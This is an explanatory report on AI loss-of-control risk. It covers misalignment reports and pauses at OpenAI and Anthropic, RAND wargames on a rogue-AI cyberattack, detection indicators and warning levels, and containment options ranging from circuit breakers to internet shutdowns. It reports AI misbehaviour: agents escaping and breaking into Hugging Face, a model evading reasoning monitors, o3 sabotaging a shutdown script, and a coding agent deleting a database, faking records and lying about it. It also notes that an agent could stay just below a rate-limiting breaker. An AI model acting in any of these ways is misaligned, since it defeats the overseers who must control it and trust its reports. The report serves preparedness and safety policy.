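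OpenAI published the case under a reporting scheme it announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By late November it had published more than two dozen cases under the scheme. Publishing minor cases as well as serious ones gives outsiders a better idea of how often strange behaviour has no serious consequences.

### Too narrow or unnecessary

Mowshowitz welcomed the suspension of the long-horizon model but thought OpenAI might be fixing symptoms. He argued that a developer can make progress by using each incident to find the underlying problem, but that one who keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb". He also saw a problem with the August pause, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz inferred that either the fault also affected models that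 had not been exposed to the agents' message board, or OpenAI had not rolled back every model that needed it.

The September escape partly supports his criticism. It involved a configuration error and an agent willing to use it. Better security can fix only the error, and OpenAI's restart conditions in October dealt mainly with that.

Better monitoring helps only while models can't evade it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic has admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us" that its models' misalignment was so severe.

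California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and most of the incidents probably wouldn't count as loss of control under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But OpenAI's own statements give the complaint some support. On 16 September, 19 days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI said that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* reported.

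Anthropic came closest to arguing that broad pauses were unnecessary. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its later review found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandboxes during recent internal evaluations, which gives some support to a narrow response. But two weeks after the August statement, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and that pause was probably in effect when it made the statement. The company argued against stopping whole models, so it can't be counted as an opponent of every pause.

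Commercial interests are another reason for suspicion. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to go public, and a company in that position benefits from looking careful. The August pause was convenient for OpenAI, which needed stronger safeguards before it could release Astra anyway. By 1 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, it was planning to release the model soon.

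The September halt is harder to explain this way. It interrupted OpenAI's most advanced work without warning, after the company had announced that its training environment was safer. The flaws found during those 11 days are good evidence that the halt was useful, whatever the company's motives.

Outsiders could judge these motives better if they could check the restart conditions themselves. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Altman had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of this. Another assessor, Apollo Research, may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them.

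## RAND's exercise with an unattributed cyberattack

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their work in 2026, they knew whose models had misbehaved, but a government under attack may not know whether it faces another state, a terrorist group or an AI system that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about this problem at RAND, an American non-profit that researches public policy. The exercise is part of a series on crises that might come with artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

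### The attack and the players

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours, and players didn't have to prepare. They acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and asked them what the president should do.

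In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible for a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

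Fifty people took part, 33 of them analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The officials included both current and former ones:

| Session | Senior officials ("principals") | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

### Responses that rule one another out

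In every session, the players discussed who was most likely to have attacked, because they wanted to respond very differently to each suspect:

| If the culprit was | The players wanted to | China's part in this |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
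| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If a rogue AI was responsible for the attack, mobilising would waste effort and antagonise a government whose help the United States needed. If China was responsible, trying to cooperate would give it time to prepare its next move.

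The logistics manager didn't have this problem, because a compromised agent was the worst case for every response. In RAND's scenario, each response has its own worst case. These invented figures show the harm from each on a scale where higher is worse:

| Response | If China is responsible | If a rogue AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 40 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 90 | 30 |
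| Hold off on both and investigate | 60 | 60 |

Two officials can both "assume the worst" and choose different actions. One who mainly fears China can mobilise, risking a loss of 100, while one who mainly fears a rogue AI can cooperate, risking a loss of 90. The minimax rule favours holding off, but the officials must agree on the figures before they can use it.

If they can, cooperation has the lowest expected harm when the probability that China is responsible is below 50%, holding off does between 50% and 67%, and mobilisation does above 67%. At even odds, the lowest expected harm is 60. If the officials knew the culprit, they could choose the right response each time and reduce the average to 35. Attribution is therefore very valuable here, provided it doesn't take too long. Players in all four sessions suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

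But officials may not need to know exactly who or what was behind the attack. Cooperation with China suits both a terrorist attack and a rogue AI, so the most urgent question is whether China did it. With these figures, investigators could justify cooperating without proving China's innocence, as long as they could show that China was no more than 50% likely to be responsible.

The players also wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, which can be separate questions. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory, technical evidence would point to China, but the best response would probably still be to work with China to stop them. Likewise, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI owned the agents but apparently didn't intend the attack.

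The choice may also be less stark than the players thought. They wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a country can put its forces on alert without moving them towards Taiwan. It could still ask China for help, though China might not believe the alert was defensive.

### Measures that don't depend on the culprit

Many players thought that by the second turn, the agents might have spread too far for any response to work well. The best chance to limit the harm therefore came earlier, when nobody knew who was responsible. The players identified several no-regret measures for that stage:

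- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as those for command and communications
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These measures make sense whoever is responsible, but officials could still regret some of them. If they isolate a data centre that turns out not to be compromised, they will have cut off its customers, possibly including hospitals, for nothing. They therefore still need some reason to suspect that particular data centre. Plans for neutralising robots, by contrast, do little harm until somebody carries them out.

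Players in every session also wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected. They doubted that the government could organise a large-scale shutdown, and they worried about its effects on the economy and the public. They preferred to switch off only the riskiest systems but didn't know which those were. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to unplug, but it wasn't detailed enough.

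Officials could ground every airliner on 11 September 2001 because air traffic controllers already knew where the planes were and could talk to the pilots. The government has no comparable way to reach every networked robot, vehicle and water pump. It would have to work with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Smith and colleagues also note that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing.

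Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since a compromised system might not obey an order sent to its software. In two sessions, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. The security concern is serious because an attacker who gained remote control of the switches could cause the shutdown officials were trying to avoid. Hand-operated switches avoid this risk, but using them on thousands of machines is slow.

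### Fear of another attack

The players didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

This is partly reasonable, because holding off costs more if another attack comes in the meantime. With the other figures unchanged, the cost of holding off has a large effect on how sure officials need to be before they mobilise:

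| Harm from holding off | Cooperate if the probability that China did it is | Hold off if it is | Mobilise if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 33% | 33% to 83% | above 83% |
| 60 | below 50% | 50% to 67% | above 67% |
| 70 | below 58% | never | above 58% |

In the last row, officials should mobilise at a probability of 60%, although they have a 40% chance of confronting the wrong opponent. They accept a lower standard of evidence because they fear another attack, even though they know no more about who is responsible.

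No-regret measures have the opposite effect. If stronger defences meant that holding off caused a harm of only 50, officials could wait for better evidence unless they were more than 83% sure that China was responsible. A committee that feels it must do something should therefore start with these measures.

The United States could also take steps that test an explanation, such as asking China to isolate a particular data centre or share records of attacks on Chinese systems. Like the diversion of Korean Air Flight 85, this would be useful in itself and provide some evidence. China's help would slow a rogue AI, and a refusal would be a reason for suspicion. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since a guilty government might cooperate to gain time.

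Such a request needs a channel that both governments already trust. Players in all four sessions wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that the two countries would need each other's help to manage a crisis set off by autonomous agents. It points out that their leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is encouraging but modest, because agreeing on a principle is much easier than sharing information about compromised networks during an attack.

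### How much four sessions can show

The exercise is better evidence of what people like the players would worry about than of what would work. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, who aren't responsible for such decisions in real life. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and Smith and colleagues don't say whether its recommendations differed from the other groups'. But attribution was central in all four sessions, including the officials', so the analysts weren't the only ones who focused on it.

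RAND also chose many of the players for their knowledge of AI or interest in it. These players may have taken the possibility of a rogue AI more seriously than a real committee would, especially in the first turn. A real committee might blame a familiar enemy sooner.

RAND withheld the culprit's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so they were likely to discuss attribution. The more interesting finding is that the responses conflict. This is an argument about what the United States can do at the same time, and its strength doesn't depend on how many players agreed with it.

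The exercise's biggest simplification is that the players learned the truth after a week. Public attribution took four months in the SolarWinds case, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. In a real crisis, officials might have to act on a suspicion for months, or might receive a confident attribution that later proves wrong.

RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, so the players didn't have to deal with the consequences of their earlier advice, which is the hardest part of having assumed the wrong worst case. They could reconsider the advice, but a group that had recommended confronting China didn't then have to persuade an angry Chinese government to help.

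Finally, RAND didn't measure results. Its analysts picked out the main themes from notes taken during the discussions, and they don't report how many players favoured each response or whether any plan would have saved lives. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. These would be more useful than repeating the original exercise because they could show whether faster attribution changes what players recommend.

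### Later exercises

The series has grown quickly. Girven, writing for RAND in October 2025, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The later exercises' findings on attribution mostly match those of Robot Insurgency, but none of them repeats its choice between confronting China and cooperating with it against a confirmed rogue AI.

The closest exercise is Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. In the scenario, China has developed an AI system that rapidly repairs weaknesses in its networks, shutting out American spies. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, the evidence pointed towards China, but the attacks could also have come from an AI outside its operators' control or from a third party. Many players still argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging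 the Chinese system before the United States lost its remaining access. This supports the finding that fear of waiting encourages escalation, and shows that players may escalate even when they know they could be blaming the wrong culprit.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China ran an influence campaign that exploited public anger about AI, then moved on to physical attacks. Players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. Like the players in Robot Insurgency, the report recommends faster attribution.

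Inverted Rook, a separate RAND wargame, includes emergency managers and private infrastructure operators, the kind of people who would have to carry out a targeted shutdown. RAND's *A New Wargame for a New Kind of Crisis* (2026) warns that officials may not know at first whether simultaneous failures are an attack or a coincidence. It still argues that the federal government would be worse off waiting, and it recommends clarifying the government's powers in advance so that officials can act sooner.

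European officials faced a different difficulty in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials each. The players knew that criminals were using a particular AI model for cyberattacks, but they spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree in advance on triggers for treating an incident as one. So attribution alone isn't enough to produce a quick response. Like the American players, they also discussed strengthening critical infrastructure, which makes it less likely that this idea came only from American analysts.

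Participants in an exercise about biological weapons also gave highest priority to a no-regret measure: better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help whether an outbreak was an accident or an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes the exercise, which ran for ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

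The number of sessions makes this agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Most of the exercises use the same two-turn format, and RAND's researchers helped to design them and summarise the discussions. If the format encourages players to ask for more information and more planning, every exercise that uses it will produce the same request.

Attribution also can't settle every dispute between people who fear different worst cases. In an exercise that RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company then claims to have achieved it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players disagreed about how to respond, even though they had no attacker to identify. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American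 work or hinder China's, while those who mainly feared unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Each group's precaution would make the other group's worst case more likely.

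## Response plans for AI systems out of control

Players in RAND's exercises kept asking for plans made before a crisis. Researchers have proposed several, but have written mostly about what to switch off and much less about how officials would know when to do it.

### Signs that could set off a response

In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments had no common list of warning signs and relied mostly on AI developers to notice a problem, with little outside checking. Nobody may be watching when someone modifies and runs an open-source model.

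The report defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". That is a reasonable description, but a response triggered by it would start late, because officials would have to wait for the consequences. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work once a system controls significant resources. They want governments and developers to agree on detection criteria, and those criteria would have to work early, when the evidence is poor.

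Many developers already have another kind of trigger in their frontier safety policies, which promise particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes a Chinese example from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. These lines are based on what a model can do, and an uncompromised model can be just as capable as a compromised one, so crossing a line doesn't show whether a model has been compromised. It does mean that a compromise would be more harmful, so operators should act at a lower probability of one.

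Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) try to fill this gap in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list worrying behaviours, then look for evidence that they are happening. The list for AI has seven indicators.

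To judge an indicator, the logistics manager needs to know how much more often a compromised agent would show it than a sound one. The manager started with a 2% probability of compromise, and shutting the agent down was the cheapest choice only if that probability rose above 64.8%. A single indicator could raise it above that threshold only if a compromised agent was about 90 times as likely to show the indicator as a sound one. For example, if 90% of compromised agents showed it, at most about 1% of sound agents could show it.

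| Indicator | What staff might see | Could a sound system do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (pursuing hidden aims while seeming to comply) | Missing reasoning or invented explanations | Yes, because sound models also explain themselves badly |
| Manipulation | Different behaviour towards vulnerable users | Sometimes, because models adapt to their users |
| Deception | False statements | Yes, by mistake, unless records show that it had the right information |
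| Self-preservation | Interference with a shutdown command | Rarely, if its instructions were clear |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected connections, or requests for more access | Sometimes, because of a wrong setting |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Good results in training and bad ones in new situations | Yes, because any system can fail at an unfamiliar task |
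| Drift | Behaviour that slowly gets worse | Yes, for example after an update |

Self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition look the most useful, because they involve actions that a firewall or operating system can record. Most of the others require staff to judge what the system was trying to do. Drift and misgeneralisation usually take longer than an hour to show.

A model that sabotages its own shutdown is not reliably acting for its operators, whatever the reason. But the sabotage doesn't show that the model has a larger plan if ordinary models sometimes do the same. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions reduced this behavior in follow-up tests but didn't eliminate it for every model.

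### Warning levels

The institute's scheme also has six warning levels, from 0 to 5, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. Level 1 applies when the indicators appear only in research, Level 2 when there are isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 when there is a consistent pattern. Level 4, "severe", covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of deliberate concealment, or measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down, corrections no longer work, and people are being harmed on a large scale.

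These levels describe the state of AI as a whole, so a manager can't use them to judge whether a particular agent is sound. The levels may also be too easy to reach. In 2025, the coding agent that wiped a production database created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, then falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find indicators of deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. They join the conditions for Level 4 with "and/or", so on a literal reading, this one quickly contained incident was enough to put the whole world at "severe".

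The three labels also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all describe the same cover-up. Officials who counted them as separate evidence would make the same mistake as someone who treated the two hijack signals from Korean Air Flight 85 as independent.

The institute takes no position on which level applies now. It acknowledges that the systems involved may already be widely used by Level 4, and that events at the higher levels may move too fast for people to respond. A government that waited for a widespread pattern might therefore act too late. But under the literal wording, a government could already have declared an emergency over one database.

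Operators can avoid much of this problem by responding to weak signs with mild measures. Restricting the logistics agent required a probability of only about 1%, so an unexplained connection is enough evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works similarly. A more disruptive measure should require evidence from separate records, such as a firewall log and a cloud company's billing data. The hardest cases are those in which a measure is so disruptive that no available sign is strong enough to justify it.

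### Who may order a stop

Inside a company, the owners can settle this question in advance, as Colonial Pipeline did by letting any employee stop work. It is harder when the company running the system hasn't noticed the problem or refuses to act. New laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to plan for emergencies and report them. Zhang and colleagues give these deadlines:

| Law or code | What the developer must report | Deadline |
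|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also identify and respond to critical incidents, including loss of control. The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show by other means that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

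Reporting an incident doesn't stop it by itself, and even the 24-hour deadline is long compared with the speed of the Hugging Face break-in. A company also can't report an attack it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took days to discover that its agents were responsible for the break-in. Prompt reports are more useful for warning other possible victims and helping officials connect separate incidents.

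The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is better suited to a dangerous product than to a runaway system, because withdrawing a model from sale doesn't switch off copies that have already escaped.

In the United States, state governors may be able to use much older laws. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, these laws can allow them to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A governor might therefore be able to close a data centre under a law written for floods and enemy attacks, but couldn't close one in another state or country.

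China has a more settled structure. Its Emergency Response Law divides any emergency into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including model tampering, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

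This helps Chinese officials, who have used the same phases for natural disasters and epidemics and don't have to invent a chain of command during the crisis. But a familiar structure doesn't supply the technical evidence. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped and say its rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their own proposals are mostly about prevention, and they compare these to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

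Axios reported in October 2026 that AI laboratories were also planning for crises in private. This planning is worthwhile, but a private plan is of limited use if it depends on people outside the company. A cloud provider needs to know in advance whose orders to obey in an emergency and how to verify them. Otherwise, an intruder could impersonate the laboratory and get an uncompromised system switched off, or the provider could waste hours looking for someone with authority.

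### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher has the most detailed scheme for what to do once somebody has the authority to act. An AI system operating worldwide depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Containment means denying it enough of these that it can no longer operate freely. He lists them roughly in order of the harm that shutting them down would do to everyone else, and divides responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Each class has one set of measures for a system that deliberately resists control and another for accidents:

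| Class | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: At most one data centre | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, and points where a person must approve |
| 1: Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Divide or shut down networks, deny computing power, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
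| 2: Widespread shutdown | Shut down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries, and cutting the links between their infrastructure |

Class 0 includes almost everything a single company can do, such as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1. A system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread much further, so officials would seldom need to close only two or three data centres.

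His circuit-breakers for accidents trip when a measurement passes a limit. For example, a power grid disconnects equipment when the current's frequency becomes abnormal. An operator could similarly stop AI agents that start too many machines or make too many payments in an hour. Like a rocket's data-loss timer, the breaker would work without anyone finding out whether the agents were sound.

A circuit breaker that limits how many actions an agent can take per hour is sensible and easy to add, but a system that knows about it can stay just below the limit. Suppose a company's logistics agent normally makes up to 300 payments an hour and the company sets the breaker at 600. The breaker will rarely stop an uncompromised agent, but a compromised one can make 599 fraudulent payments an hour without tripping it.

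Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit-breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This design is right for a data centre but could be wrong for an AI system that balances a power grid. It would also let an attacker cause a shutdown by interfering with the breaker.

Officials would escalate in steps against a hostile system, with the more drastic steps needing approval from higher in the government. Their first step would depend on how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. The threat ranges from a nuisance, if the system is weak and has few connections, to the worst case, if it is capable and deeply embedded. Many weak copies spread across cloud servers and household devices might each do little harm but be very hard to remove.

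Response measures work best when a capable system has just escaped and still depends on machines that people can identify, a period Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". As with the logistics agent, this is also when the evidence is weakest.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Because the scheme doesn't cover detection or verification, officials would have to find their own way to tell an accident from an attack. Gruetzemacher's examples show that this would be hard. In one kind of accident, AI systems embedded in several industries begin to reinforce one another's behaviour, and the result looks like a coordinated attack even though none was intended.

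Treating an attack as an accident could be a serious mistake, because the circuit-breaker would reset after a short interruption and the hostile system would return with more information about how people respond. The opposite mistake could also be serious, since officials may keep networks off while they search for an enemy that doesn't exist.

Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. This is plausible once a system has disabled a city's water supply, but the scheme works best before anything so obvious has happened. It gives officials the least help with its most dangerous decision, whether to launch a Class 2 response. Gruetzemacher says this response needs extremely high-confidence verification, which officials may not get quickly.

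His rule for moving up a class also leaves out the probability of a false alarm. He suggests that each class becomes justified when the incident would do about as much damage as the containment. Suppose a Class 1 shutdown costs $100 billion and would prevent $150 billion of damage if a hostile system is loose. The shutdown is then worthwhile only if the probability that one is loose is above 67%. If it would prevent $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 10%, or 20% if the shutdown works only half the time. Officials therefore need to estimate the probability that the threat is real and the probability that the shutdown would work, as well as the size of the two harms.

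### When to lift containment

Gruetzemacher argues that containment of a hostile system must stay in place until people have neutralised the threat, including any hidden copies. He describes a system that splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their controls, it reassembles the system.

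The rule is sound if the threat is real, but officials could never satisfy it after a false alarm, because there would be no system to neutralise. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" for checks. He says people could be nearly certain if they replaced the affected network and computing equipment or left some of the controls on indefinitely, but he doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage had been close to existential.

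Officials therefore need to decide in advance how much searching is enough, as CISA did for agencies that had used the tainted SolarWinds software. Suppose a network shutdown costs $1 billion a day and there is a 20% chance that a hostile AI system caused the incident. If one did, each day of searching has a 30% chance of finding and removing it, and lifting the shutdown before it is removed will lead to $30 billion of damage.

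Another day of searching is worthwhile while the probability is above about 11%, because at that point a day's search prevents $1 billion of damage on average. After one day without finding anything, the probability is 14.9%, so the search should continue. After two days it is 10.9%, so officials should restore the network. If the system could do $3 trillion of damage, they should search for 16 days.

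As with repeated resets, more days of searching achieve little if the searchers keep missing the same hidden copy. The time would then be better spent on a different method, or on protecting the systems that the copy would attack.

### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), considers what options might remain if a hostile AI system had spread around the world. Vermeer chose three measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. His analysis, too, assumes that officials have already established that the system is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat.

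One measure is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the system can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer looks at three ways of doing this:

- **Stopping the routes:** The largest network companies tell one another where to send traffic. If they all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.
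- **Stopping the address book:** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States, so this may be the most practical approach. Stored copies of the records would keep many sites working for about a day.
- **Cutting the connections:** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

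Losing the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into numerical addresses, would probably hinder people more than the AI. People need names because they can't remember long numbers, while a program can store the numbers and use them directly.

All these methods would do great harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the systems that run power and water supplies use the internet. None would remove the hostile AI system, so people would have to hunt for it without the internet to coordinate them. If the alarm was false, they would also have lost one of the main ways to find that out and tell everyone to reconnect.

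### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and can damage electronics. Near its peak, the pulse could put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may well have similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how well such an attack would work without carrying one out.

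Each detonation would also cover a fairly small area. He estimates that the strongest part of the pulse would reach about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The attack might do more damage to power lines than to computers. That could deprive the AI of electricity, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and the people fighting the AI. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that officials would do better to cut the power if they know which data centres to target.

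### AI that hunts other AI

The remaining measure is to release AI tools against the hostile system. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the system needs. A "hunter/killer" would find and delete copies of the system. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures and would do less damage to infrastructure, but nobody has shown that they would work.

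A tool with strict limits may lose to a hostile system that has none, but giving the tool the same freedom might let it escape control too. A built-in off switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the hostile system might find the switch first. However, the hunter could openly use whole data centres, while the hostile system would have to steal computing power. Gruetzemacher would use such tools after containment, to remove what is left of the hostile system, because the tools can't quickly cut off the data centres and networks it needs.

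If the alarm were false, there would be no rogue AI for the vermin to compete with. They would still spread through working computers and slow or stop them, so the government that released them would cause the kind of emergency it was trying to prevent.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures in layers, with tools first, limits on the internet next and the pulse only as a last resort. Even so, he doubts they would be reliable. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

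### When the false alarm is the catastrophe

If the logistics company shuts down an agent that isn't compromised, it loses $50 million. With the most drastic measures, responding to a false alarm could kill more people than most real incidents would. Suppose an electromagnetic pulse attack would kill 10 million people through the loss of power, and had a 10% chance of stopping an AI system that would otherwise kill a billion. Ignoring retaliation, the attack would save lives on average only if the threat were more than 10% likely to be real.

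If there is also a 20% chance that another country retaliates with nuclear weapons and kills a billion people, the attack would cause 210 million deaths on average. Even if officials were certain of the threat, the attack would prevent only 100 million deaths on average, so they should never launch it. If the AI would otherwise kill all eight billion people, the attack would be justified only if the threat were at least about 26% likely. That threshold is lower for anyone who also counts future generations. These figures are invented, but they show that the risk of retaliation can matter more than the direct damage, and that a terrible threat doesn't by itself justify a measure that probably won't stop it.

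Automatic triggers are especially dangerous. If a detector wrongly reported a catastrophic AI attack on only one day in a thousand, connecting it to a national power shutdown would still black out the country every two years and nine months on average. To keep false shutdowns to one a century, the detector could be wrong on only one day in about 36,500. Nobody could establish such a low error rate by testing it for a few years.

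Gruetzemacher generally opposes circuit-breakers for Class 2 for this reason, but he thinks breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful if people had lost the ability to contain a system effectively. He also says that protocols may be needed to shut down infrastructure by default when nobody can reach the people who control it. But communications also fail for harmless reasons, as they did before safety officials destroyed the Electron rocket, which was working properly. A default shutdown of a country's power should therefore require much more than a loss of contact.

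### Making a shutdown cheaper

One way to address the danger of overreaction is to make shutdowns less damaging. Suppose the logistics company trains more dispatchers, keeps a daily copy of its orders on a separate computer and practises running the fleet by telephone. If this reduces the cost of shutting down a sound agent from $50 million to $20 million, and a compromised one from $55 million to $25 million, the probability of compromise needed to justify a shutdown falls from 64.8% to 22.5%. A single alarm from the manager's check, which puts the probability at 26.9%, would then justify a shutdown.

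The company would then have more false alarms, because it would shut the agent down on weaker evidence. But each would cost less than half as much as before, and the company would be better prepared for a power cut or an ordinary software failure. Preparation is therefore worthwhile even if the agent is never compromised, provided it isn't too expensive to maintain.

Gruetzemacher makes the same argument for whole countries. Leaders may refuse to shut down infrastructure even when they should, because they fear the consequences. He would start with supplies of food, medicine and power. Food is probably the easiest, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, although he says no state has acted on their work. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly puts resilience at the centre of a competitive national AI strategy.

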